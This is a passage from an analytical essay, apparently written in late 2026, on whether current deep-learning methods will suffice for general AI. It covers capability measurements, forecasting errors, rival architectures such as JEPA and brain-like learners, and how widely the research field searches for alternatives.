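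*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that time horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the gain could have been anything from a tenth of a doubling to nearly four doublings. METR had too few very long tasks to be more precise, and had often guessed how long people would need for them.

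The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's graph shows both steps as the same height. If he is right, the recent doublings are more impressive than some of the earlier ones.

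Horizons in real work look much shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated METR horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap is too large to be noise, but its cause is hard to identify because the companies' tasks differ from METR's in so many ways.

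METR has also tried to measure whether AI speeds up AI research. Its main estimate, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives more detail. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times, and its estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes other developers' models. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

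METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides similar evidence from a small experiment. Researchers randomly assigned people to use either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. The Fable 5 users needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight.

Faster progress is not by itself evidence that present methods suffice, because a method with a limit would reach it sooner. It does support Demski's fallback position, in which today's models help find whatever is missing, though they aren't yet doing this alone. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined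 tasks of a few days, but people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

### Mathematics and the forecasts that were too low

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, including a version that the proof checker Lean can verify. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no efficient algorithm can improve even slightly on the best known approximations unless P = NP. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the conjecture, described the proof's construction as completely new. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November.

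Hardly anyone saw this coming. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own:

| What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
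| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, were among those who most underestimated progress. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as what they expected within six months took between six and 18. In July 2025, when former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted the progress in mathematics, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Todd himself had put the chance of a major mathematical result by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because he thought there might be a gap between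 solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

Anyone who expected a stall in 2025 or 2026 should take this seriously. But most of the forecasts in the table are about how fast AI improves at tasks that are easy to score. Forecasters can greatly underestimate the pace of progress in mathematics and still be right about which kinds of work present methods will eventually cover. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

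The proofs count most strongly against TsviBT's rival explanation, that the models mostly absorb what people have already worked out, because nobody had proved the Unique Games Conjecture. TsviBT could reply that he asked for many interesting concepts, not one construction, and that a proof can be new while recombining known techniques, but that is a much narrower claim than the search-engine comparison suggested.

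But when evidence makes one explanation much less likely, every explanation that fits the evidence becomes more likely, including the unwelcome ones. Suppose someone thought there was a 40% chance that models are acquiring general intelligence, a 30% chance that they excel only where a computer can check the answers, and a 30% chance that they absorb the human record. Suppose also that the mathematical results of 2026 had a probability of 60%, 50% and 5% under these explanations, respectively. The probability of general intelligence would then rise to 59% and that of absorbing the human record would fall to 4%, but the probability that models excel only at checkable answers would also rise, to 37%.

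### Success where a computer can check the answer

The checkable-answers explanation starts from the fact that developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which needs a reward for each attempt. A proof checker or a set of software tests can provide millions of rewards a day, while it may take years to learn whether someone chose a good research question. If this explains recent progress, the gap in AI performance between checkable work and other work should grow as developers spend more on this kind of training.

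Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see just such a "growing chasm". When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress sped up on three of four measures when reasoning models arrived, and that those three lean heavily on programming and mathematics. (It had only about a year of earlier data for the fourth, so it could have missed a change there.)

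METR's newest tests are also consistent with the explanation. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the time-horizon work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added longer tasks and some that require judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs clearly useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

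Forecasting is the best counterexample so far. A forecast can take months to check, yet *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best AI forecasters came within 0.26 points per question of a team of ten professionals, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team had trailed by 20 points. But developers can train on old questions whose answers are already known, so forecasting may be easier to check than it seems.

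Checkability also can't explain every weakness. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs finished models. Inference code is about as easy to test as anything in AI research, so the lack of a checker probably didn't cause those failures.

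A good test would give AI systems the same kind of open-ended research every year and have experts judge the resulting papers without knowing who wrote them. The experts should also judge papers by human researchers, since reviewers reject many of those too. If AI papers start to pass a few years after AI mastered the checkable parts of the same work, the gap between the two was a delay. If scores on the checkable parts reach their ceiling and the papers still fail, the claim that present methods suffice is in serious doubt, at least for definitions of AGI that include doing original research.

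### Uneven reliability

Some critics think the models' best performance is impressive but their worst is worrying. If they are right, a model that can prove a famous conjecture should still fail unpredictably at ordinary work, and further training should raise its best performance more than its worst. In the OpenAI data that Udinmwen describes, agents completed only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. That is consistent with poor worst-case performance, but it doesn't show whether the agents fail at random or lack some particular skill.

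Small error rates add up over long tasks. If a model makes fatal errors at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour of work, its chance of finishing a task of length $t$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Its horizon at 50% success is $\ln 2/\lambda$, and its horizon at 99% is $-\ln 0.99/\lambda$, which is 69 times shorter. A model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of only about ten minutes at 99%. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, so this is a rough guide, but it helps explain why a model can do impressive things and still be a poor replacement for an employee.

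By the same formula, the growth in horizons is evidence against a fixed floor. An increase from five hours to 12 would mean that the rate of fatal errors had fallen by more than half. The trend in consistency on easy tasks would settle the matter. Researchers could give each new generation of models fresh tasks that people find easy, and count a task as passed only if the model succeeds on every attempt. If that score stays flat for several generations while the models' other scores keep rising, ordinary training isn't fixing the problem. A steady rise towards 99% would greatly weaken this explanation.

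### Learning from little data, and learning on the job

People learn from far less data than models do. Meta trained Llama 3 (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. A child who has heard 100 million words by age twelve has had about 100,000 times less. A model that passed TsviBT's test by matching current LLMs with 300 times less data would still need several hundred times as much language as the child.

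The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, which leaves little room for stored knowledge. This weakens the possible reply that evolution did the brain's pretraining. The genome could hold a better learning procedure, which is what the critics think deep learning lacks.

If the models learn poorly and succeed only because they train on so many examples, they should do badly wherever examples are scarce. Some results count against a simple version of this explanation. Bakshi acknowledges that GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt in 2020. The proofs of 2026 also had no close examples to copy, though in mathematics a model can generate its own practice problems and have a program check its answers. Scarce human data may therefore matter only where such practice is impossible, in which case this explanation is largely the same as the one about checkable answers.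 Researchers could test the rest of the explanation by giving a model and some human experts the same small body of material from a field that has never appeared online, and comparing how quickly each becomes competent.

A related complaint is that the models don't keep learning, because developers normally fix their weights when training ends. An agent can keep notes and reread them, but doing so doesn't change its weights. On this view, an AI worker should be nearly as good in its first week as in its sixth month, whereas a new employee improves a lot over that time. Naam's short horizons inside companies would make sense if much of the work depends on knowledge that employees pick up over time and never write down.

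However, agents now finish tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, so notes and long prompts evidently replace some of what people keep in memory. A developer can also retrain a model on records of its own work. The decisive test would compare two copies of one model in the same job, one with six months of accumulated notes and one with only the company's ordinary documents. If the first copy's advantage is as large as an experienced employee's over a new hire, lasting changes to the weights aren't necessary.

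### Whether the claim can fail

Critics also complain that the meaning of "the present paradigm" has already expanded in a way that makes the claim that present methods suffice impossible to refute. Someone who argued in 2021 that predicting text would never be enough, and that models would have to learn from the results of their own actions, can fairly say that the reasoning models of 2024 proved them right, but supporters of deep learning count the same models as a success for their own approach.

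Supporters reply that they predicted gradual change all along. In March 2025 Todd named four drivers of progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, computation at the time of use, and the software that turns models into agents. He argued that all four would keep working through 2028, and so far they have. Most were already in use when he wrote, so he was mainly predicting that existing methods would keep working, but he also called agents "the next stage of scaling" before they had achieved much.

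The philosopher Imre Lakatos held that a research programme may keep changing its details, provided the changes lead to new successes and don't merely explain away failures. Deep learning easily meets this standard, since reinforcement learning on checkable answers brought successes in mathematics that few people expected. But meeting it shows only that a programme is making progress, not that its methods will suffice for general intelligence. Symbolic AI would also have met it for much of the 1960s.

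Putting a date in the definition easily avoids the charge. "Present methods" could mean those of December 2026, in which developers pretrain a transformer on mostly human data, train it further with feedback and rewards, let it reason before it answers, and then run it with fixed weights. A network that keeps changing its own weights as it works would then count as a departure, as would one that learns language from as few words as a child hears. If the first AGI needs either, the critics who pointed to these gaps were right, even if companies got there through gradual improvements.

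Secrecy makes it hard to apply even a definition of "present methods" tied to a date. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of a sudden jump in ability with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, quotes the company attributing the gains it could identify to human research, but Anthropic wouldn't say what that research was. METR found that faster growth in compute didn't cause the later acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the estimates of how much its algorithms had improved. Some of the best evidence that present methods suffice may therefore come from methods that outsiders have never seen.

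## The rival approaches being pursued and how widely the field searches

Several groups are trying to reach general intelligence without relying on ever-larger LLMs, and they disagree about what LLMs lack. LeCun thinks they lack a model of the physical world, Marcus thinks they lack reliable reasoning, and Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks they lack the ability to keep learning. Other researchers think transformers are merely inefficient. None of these rival approaches comes close to the best LLMs at general intellectual work, but how much that counts against them depends on how hard people have tried to make them work.

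### World models that predict abstractions

LeCun starts from a difference between text and video. An LLM can't predict with certainty which word comes next, but it can give each possible word a probability because there are only so many. Nobody knows how to do that for every possible next frame of a video. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, LeCun says that people have tried cutting video into word-like tokens, but that it doesn't work very well because most of the detail in the next frame can't be predicted from what came before.

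His Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) therefore predicts a summary of what happens next. One network, the encoder $E$, turns each observation $x$ into a list of numbers. Another network, the predictor $P$, takes the current list and an action $a$ and estimates the next list. Training reduces the error

$$\lVert P(E(x_t), a_t) - E(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2.$$

The encoder can drop whatever is unpredictable, such as the fluttering of leaves, and keep the position of an approaching car. LeCun compares this to the ideal gas law, which predicts a gas's pressure while ignoring where each molecule is. The main difficulty is that the encoder can bring the error to zero by giving the same output for every input, and then it learns nothing. LeCun calls this "collapse", and researchers have to add something to the training to prevent it.

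A system with a good world model could plan by predicting the results of different actions and searching for a sequence that reaches a goal. LeCun says a pure LLM doesn't search this way. He grants that some systems generate many candidate answers and pick the best, but he no longer counts these as pure LLMs. That makes his criticism hard to test, because developers have added search to LLMs wherever it helped.

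The clearest published demonstration of the idea came from LeCun's former colleagues at Meta in 2025. They trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of robot video. The model could then control robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, picking up and placing unfamiliar objects with a success rate of 65% to 80%. That is impressive for so little robot data, but far from general intelligence.

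LeCun left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), which raised $1.03 billion at a $3.5 billion valuation before it was three months old, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). An article on the Singapore Economic Development Board's website quotes him as saying AMI's prototypes have "some level of common sense". In September 2026, an AMI vice-president said the company was still in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

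Much of the money raised by other world-model companies backs an approach that LeCun rejects. Emulate, whose founders worked on Genie, a DeepMind system that generates interactive video frame by frame, was in talks to raise $700 million (Dina, 2026). Odyssey, which also generates video, raised $310 million in June at a $1.45 billion valuation (Dotson, 2026). World Labs, which generates three-dimensional scenes, agreed in September to join the chip maker AMD (World Labs, 2026). If LeCun is right about pixels, these companies are making useful simulators, but their approach will not lead to AGI.

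JEPA departs from the present paradigm mainly in its training. V-JEPA 2 is a transformer, so LeCun's line of work may have split from LLMs later than Alexander's tree suggests. But a mature JEPA system would learn mostly by watching, and it would process information as lists of numbers without needing to produce text.

### Brain-like AGI

Byrnes expects AI researchers to end up with roughly the design that evolution produced. His theory, described in an Asterisk essay, divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem, mostly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, starts out knowing almost nothing and builds a model of the world over a lifetime. The steering subsystem, mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely fixed at birth and supplies the rewards that determine what the learning subsystem learns.

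The theory has to explain how a fixed brainstem can reward things it has no concept of. A scientist who makes a mistake in front of someone she admires feels shame, though evolution could not have wired in the idea of a respected colleague. Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do from the thoughts active in the learning subsystem, so that a learned concept comes to trigger an innate reaction.

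The corresponding AI design is continuous model-based reinforcement learning. The system would build a model of the world, use it to predict the results of actions, and keep changing its weights as it learned. Developers already use model-based reinforcement learning in games and robotics, though without continual learning.

Byrnes argues that imitation can't produce such a learner. Suppose developers train a transformer to copy everything a person says and does, and then fix its weights. A person who studies a new subject for five years builds concepts on top of earlier ones and ends up thinking in ways nobody could have predicted. To keep copying her, the transformer would have to work out the effects of five years of changes in her brain without changing its own weights. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out what a learning algorithm will know after millions of steps is to run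 them, but a system that does this is running a learning algorithm, not just imitating one.

This seems right about pure imitation over long periods. It is a weaker objection to present methods, because developers also train models by reinforcement learning, and models learn a good deal from their prompts without any change in weights. How far such learning can go is an open question that the two-copies test described earlier (one copy of a model with six months of notes, the other without) would help to answer. Critics of Byrnes also expect developers to combine an early version of any brain-like algorithm with LLMs, so the algorithm might arrive as an improvement to them. Byrnes doubts this because he thinks imitation would hinder a brain-like learner, much as Alice would learn less if she automatically repeated whatever Bob said.

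The evidence for Byrnes's theory comes from biology. Neuroscientists reported in 2023 that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where he would expect evolution to have put detailed instructions. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending its signals to a different part of the fly's learning centre. The Asterisk essay is sympathetic to the theory but says that nobody has fully worked it out biologically or algorithmically, and that testing it would take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. Byrnes studies how to make brain-like AGI safe, not how to build it, so there is no working system to compare with an LLM and no funding round.

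### Neural networks combined with symbolic reasoning

Marcus has complained since the 1990s that neural networks learn rules unreliably. A child who understands addition can add any two numbers, while a network may do well on numbers like those in its training data and fail on others. A symbolic program applies a rule to every case, but somebody has to write the rule. A neurosymbolic system is meant to combine learning from data with reliable use of rules, by using a network to guess and a symbolic program to reason.

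DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) combines a symbolic engine with a language model. The engine uses fixed rules to deduce everything it can from a geometry problem. If that doesn't solve the problem, the language model suggests an extra point or line to draw, and the engine tries again. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, about as many as an average gold medallist.

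In 2025, however, systems from OpenAI and DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by reasoning in ordinary language, without a symbolic engine. So the hybrid design was effective but not necessary, at least for Olympiad problems.

Marcus argued in the same year that models that write and run code had vindicated the neurosymbolic approach. He has a point, since a model that uses a Python program for arithmetic is using a symbolic system. But if tools count, neurosymbolic AI is now part of the current paradigm, not a rival to it. Only a system with symbols built into the network's own reasoning would clearly depart from that paradigm.

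The large AI companies pay for most neurosymbolic work themselves, so its share of funding is hard to estimate. Purely symbolic AI never attracted much money by today's standards. Sarma and colleagues note that Cyc, the most ambitious project of the 1980s boom in expert systems, received roughly $500 million over a decade, while Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta now invest more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure.

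### Changes inside deep learning

Some researchers keep the usual training and replace the transformer. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so a text of $n$ tokens takes about $n^2/2$ comparisons, and doubling the length quadruples the work. A state-space model avoids this by carrying forward a memory $h$ of fixed size, which it updates with each new token $x$:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t.$$

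Here $A_t$ controls how much of the old memory to keep and $B_t$ how much of the new token to add. With this design, doubling the length of the text only doubles the computation. "Mamba: Linear-Time Sequence Modeling with Selective State Spaces" (2023) reported that a three-billion-parameter version of Mamba, the best-known model of this kind, did as well as transformers twice its size. But a fixed memory can't hold an arbitrarily long text word for word, so these models are worse at copying exact passages. Nvidia and Alibaba have therefore released hybrids that combine a few attention layers with layers that need less computation.

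Diffusion language models start with blanks and fill in many at a time over several rounds, so they don't have to write from left to right. This makes them fast. The start-up Inception, which raised $50 million in 2025, reported speeds above 1,000 tokens per second on ordinary AI chips. LLaDA, an academic diffusion model with eight billion parameters, roughly matched a Llama 3 model of the same size.

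Recurrent reasoning models pass their internal state through the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more computation without generating intermediate text. In 2025, a researcher at Samsung built one with only seven million parameters. It scored 45% on the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, outscoring many far larger models. Because it could only solve such puzzles, the result shows that small networks can learn some kinds of reasoning efficiently, but not whether the method scales.

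State-space and diffusion models have nearly everything in common with today's LLMs when developers pretrain them on text and then train them further with feedback and rewards. If one of them replaced the transformer, most people would call that progress within deep learning.

| Approach | What LLMs lack, according to its supporters | What it would keep from today's LLMs | Funding by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
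| JEPA | A model of the physical world | Deep networks, perhaps transformers | $1.03 billion for AMI |
| Brain-like AGI | Continual learning | Learning networks of some kind | Little beyond research |
| Neurosymbolic systems | Reliable reasoning | Often a whole LLM | Mostly inside large companies |
| State-space models | Cheap handling of long texts | Nearly everything except some or all attention | Mostly inside large companies |
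| Diffusion models | Speed, and freedom to write in any order | Pretraining and further training on text | $50 million for Inception, plus work inside large companies |
| Recurrent reasoning models | Long reasoning without written steps | Most of the architecture | Mostly research projects |

### Whether large communities find what individuals miss

Darwin, Galton and Weismann each missed an alternative, but they worked largely alone. The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber replied to Stanford that a scientific community might conceive of alternatives its individual members miss. Godfrey-Smith thinks eliminative inference depends unusually heavily on the community, which must be reasonably large and have the right incentives. Modern science is far bigger and better connected than Victorian science, so perhaps it misses fewer serious rivals.

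*Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (Stanford 2015) argues that changes in how scientists are supported have narrowed the range of ideas they pursue. Until the middle of the nineteenth century, most scientists lived on private wealth, patronage or some other job. Nobody paid them to do research, so they could pursue whatever odd ideas they liked. Once science became a profession, their income depended on what colleagues thought of their work. After the Second World War, governments began to fund particular projects through peer review, so scientists had to persuade a panel before they started. The physicist Luis Alvarez said that no group of peers would have approved the large bubble chamber he built.

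Kuhn thought young scientists were the most likely to have revolutionary ideas, but the growth of very large projects put them under the direction of older scientists. At the US National Institutes of Health, the median age at which researchers with a PhD won their first major grant rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002. People under 40 received more than half of the competitive awards in 1980 but less than 17% in 2003.

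Stanford cites direct evidence of bias against rivals. In a 2000 experiment, reviewers gave higher ratings to fictitious studies of conventional treatments than to equally strong studies of unorthodox ones. The complaints he quotes from scientists about funding are weaker evidence, as he partly admits, because any system that turns people down will make them complain. And scientists may now start later because there is more to learn. He makes a good case that the incentives have narrowed, but he doesn't show that communities now think of fewer alternatives. That would require comparing the gains from larger communities with the losses from caution, and nobody knows how to do that.

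Better communication can also hurt a field's search. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists who choose between two methods, try the one that looks better, and share their results. Tightly connected groups agreed sooner but more often chose the worse method, because a few unlucky results could lead everyone to abandon the better one.

Suppose an established method succeeds in 50% of trials and a new one in 60%. Ten laboratories each try the new method ten times and drop it if it succeeds in fewer than half of the trials. If they pool their 100 trials and decide together, the chance that they all drop it is 1.7%. If each decides from its own results, any one laboratory has a 17% chance of dropping it, but the chance that all ten do is about one in 60 million. At least one laboratory will almost certainly continue, and the others can learn from it later.

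Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found in 2017 that Zollman's effect is strong mainly when the methods are hard to tell apart and few people are testing them. An early rival to LLMs may well meet both conditions.

### How widely AI researchers search

AI has the large community that Godfrey-Smith asks for. NeurIPS, one of its main conferences, received about 1,800 papers in 2015 and more than 21,000 in 2025. But size may have drawbacks. Johan Chu and James Evans, who studied 1.8 billion citations across the sciences, found in 2021 that when a field publishes more papers a year, attention concentrates on the papers that are already famous. In AI, Joel Klinger and colleagues found in 2020 that the range of topics had stopped widening, and that companies worked on a narrower range than universities did. Nur Ahmed and colleagues calculated in 2023 that companies' share of the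 biggest AI models had grown from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

Funding is even more concentrated. AMI's $1.03 billion is about what the four big technology companies spend on AI infrastructure in 30 hours. This comparison slightly exaggerates the imbalance, because a data centre can train a JEPA as easily as an LLM, though its owner decides what to train.

Stanford's three causes apply unevenly to AI. Peer review has little power, because researchers post papers without waiting for it and companies pay for most of the expensive work. Private investors resemble the old patrons, because one of them can back an idea that everyone else thinks foolish. They gave LeCun a billion dollars to pursue a view that most of the industry rejects. But they seem to prefer famous people, and LeCun has won the Turing Award. An unknown researcher with a strange learning algorithm would have more trouble. The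 effects of very large projects are easier to see. A company that commits its chips to one training run for months will usually choose a method it expects to work.

Zollman's simulations apply as well. AI researchers read one another's papers within days and compare models on the same public tests, so a disappointing early result can put everyone off a method at once. Commercial secrecy might help here by letting laboratories reach different conclusions. (Alexander claims that they hold new proposals in reserve, which would make the search wider than it looks.)

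The available chips also affect which ideas look good. Sara Hooker, then at Google, named this the "hardware lottery" in 2020. An idea can win because it suits the computers and software of its day, even if another idea is better in principle. Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had the key ideas by the 1980s, but processors then were badly suited to them. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and she notes that a year later another group did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

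Transformers suit graphics chips well because the chips multiply large tables of numbers in parallel and a transformer can train on every token of a passage at once. Older recurrent networks had to read one token at a time. Mamba's designers had to write custom low-level code to make their model fast on the same chips. The start-up Etched has designed a chip that runs only transformers.

The hardware lottery hurts some rivals more than others. JEPA runs well on existing chips. A brain-like learner would probably do worse, because companies serve LLMs cheaply by having thousands of users share one copy of the weights. A network that kept learning from each user separately would need a different copy for each one, or at least a different set of changes to the shared copy. The expense of doing this in today's data centres may partly explain why there is no competitive continual learner.

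A failed search for rival routes supports the first-arrival claim more strongly if the search would probably have found any that existed. In the earlier example, there are either no rival routes or ten, and the first-arrival claim starts with a probability of 58%. If a search would miss ten existing routes only 20% of the time, its failure raises that probability to 70%. If it would miss them 95% of the time, the probability stays at 58%. AI researchers have probably searched well for replacements for attention, since anyone can test a small one in a few days and the reward for success is enormous. But those replacements would mostly belong to the present paradigm. Hardly anyone has spent comparable effort on fundamentally different ways of learning, so the failure to find one is weak evidence for the claim.

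The money a much better method would make is a reason to think someone would already have found one, but it is a weaker reason if the method needs years of expensive work before it earns anything, as the jet engine did. Byrnes concedes that very profitable ideas rarely go unnoticed for years, but he points out that some have, such as wheels on suitcases.

### Whether AI researchers will widen the search

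AI systems are starting to do the searching themselves. The best measurement so far is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested how well models choose experiments. It used eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent, Opus 4.8, ran the experiments every time, to separate judgement from programming skill. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip.

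Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same coding agent and no other AI help. They took the best human attempt at each task as the standard and calculated

$$\text{multiplier} = \frac{\text{computing time the expert needed}}{\text{computing time the model needed}}$$

for reaching the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, against $9,123 for a human. Since December 2025 the best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

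The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The models' speed at reaching good solutions is improving faster than their ability to find excellent ones. The tasks also had a clear score, and when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four of them, multipliers fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

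They sorted 540 of the models' submissions into four classes by originality. A "tuned" submission follows a known recipe, a "composed" one combines published parts, a "modified" one changes the structure of a part, and an "invented" one contains a part not found in the literature. None of the 540 was invented, nor were any of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts' submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, so none of those was invented either. People rarely invent a new kind of component in 40 hours of computing time, so we can't tell from this test whether models are worse at it.

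TasteVal also leaves out the choice of problem, which matters more for finding a new paradigm. Other tests of this are less flattering to the models:

- Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, gave nine models the background to 11,683 published papers and asked for new ideas. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas were motivated by a wish to connect separate lines of work, against 12% of the human ones.
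- *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals, written from the literature up to 2025, with the papers that people published in 2026. The models often picked the right topics but rarely the concrete approaches. In blind review, experts gave their lowest ratings to AI ideas that no human paper shared.
- Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly fail to pick better questions.

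These results support the same conclusion, though each has a weakness. Chen and colleagues told the models to look for gaps across several papers, which encourages ideas that connect those papers. They also didn't test the strongest models of late 2026. *IdeaTaste* scores models on how well they match what people went on to do, so a model with a good idea that nobody else had would score badly. The blind reviews partly address this problem, but reviewers may have marked ideas down for being unorthodox, as the medical reviewers in Stanford's example did.

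Sarma and colleagues record, without endorsing, the view that present systems can't make the conceptual leaps needed to invent their own successors. The new construction in the Unique Games proof counts against that view. New learning methods are harder to check than proofs but easier to check than most scientific ideas, because a developer can train a small model and measure its loss. However, many methods that look good in small models stop helping in large ones.

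The TasteVal figures don't resolve this question either. If none of 1,600 independent experiments is inventive, the true rate could still be anywhere from zero to about 0.2%, and a rate of 0.2% would mean around 2,000 inventions in a million experiments. To distinguish these possibilities, somebody would have to run far more experiments and reward originality, which Jaffe and Sherburn did not do.

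Cheap AI researchers could widen the search a great deal. An agent has no career to protect, so it can spend a month on an idea that would be too risky for a doctoral student. Models are also getting better at predicting experimental results, which would let them screen many strange ideas without testing each one. But if everyone uses the same few models, separate laboratories will tend to have the same ideas, and this kind of pooling caused problems in Zollman's simulations. The companies that own the models also own most of the chips, and they have a strong incentive to assign their AI researchers to LLMs as long as improving LLMs keeps yielding good returns.

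## How likely another change of approach is

AI researchers have changed their leading method several times since the 1950s, so the field's history gives some idea of how likely another change is. But the record is short, and estimates based on it vary widely depending on which events count as changes. Forecasts are more plentiful, but most are about when AGI will arrive, not how people will build it.

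### AI's own changes of method

In the 1950s, while Newell and Simon were writing their first symbolic programs, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a network with one layer of adjustable weights. In their 1969 analysis, Minsky and Papert proved that such a network can't compute some very simple functions. One is "exclusive or", which should output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A perceptron outputs 1 when

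$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 > \theta.$$

To output 0 when both inputs are 0, a single-layer perceptron needs $\theta \ge 0$. To output 1 for either input alone, it needs $w_1 > \theta$ and $w_2 > \theta$. But then $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta \ge \theta$, so it also outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, when it should output 0. A second layer solves the problem, but hardly anyone knew how to train one. Symbolic AI dominated the field until the 1980s, when its main product was the expert system, a program built from rules that specialists supplied.

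Neural networks came back in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a way of training several layers at once. In the 1990s they lost ground again, this time to kernel methods. These compare examples using a similarity function that works like a dot product in a much larger space, so a simple linear calculation can draw a complicated boundary. Soviet researchers had published the trick in 1964. In 1995 Vladimir Vapnik, the leading figure in kernel methods, bet his colleague Larry Jackel a dinner that by 2005 nobody in their right mind would use neural networks like those of 1995. He lost. (Jackel lost a companion bet that by 2000 people would understand why big networks work.)

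In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won an image-recognition contest with a deep network trained on two graphics chips. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for 15% of the pictures, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Researchers had the main ideas long before they had suitable chips, which fits Hooker's account of the hardware lottery. They also lacked enough labelled pictures, and most of them had stopped expecting the approach to work.

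By 2016 many people who thought about AGI expected it to come from reinforcement learning in games and simulated worlds. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol that March. In December OpenAI released Universe, a collection of more than a thousand games and other programs meant to measure and train agents' general intelligence. Within four years, models that predict text had become the leading approach.

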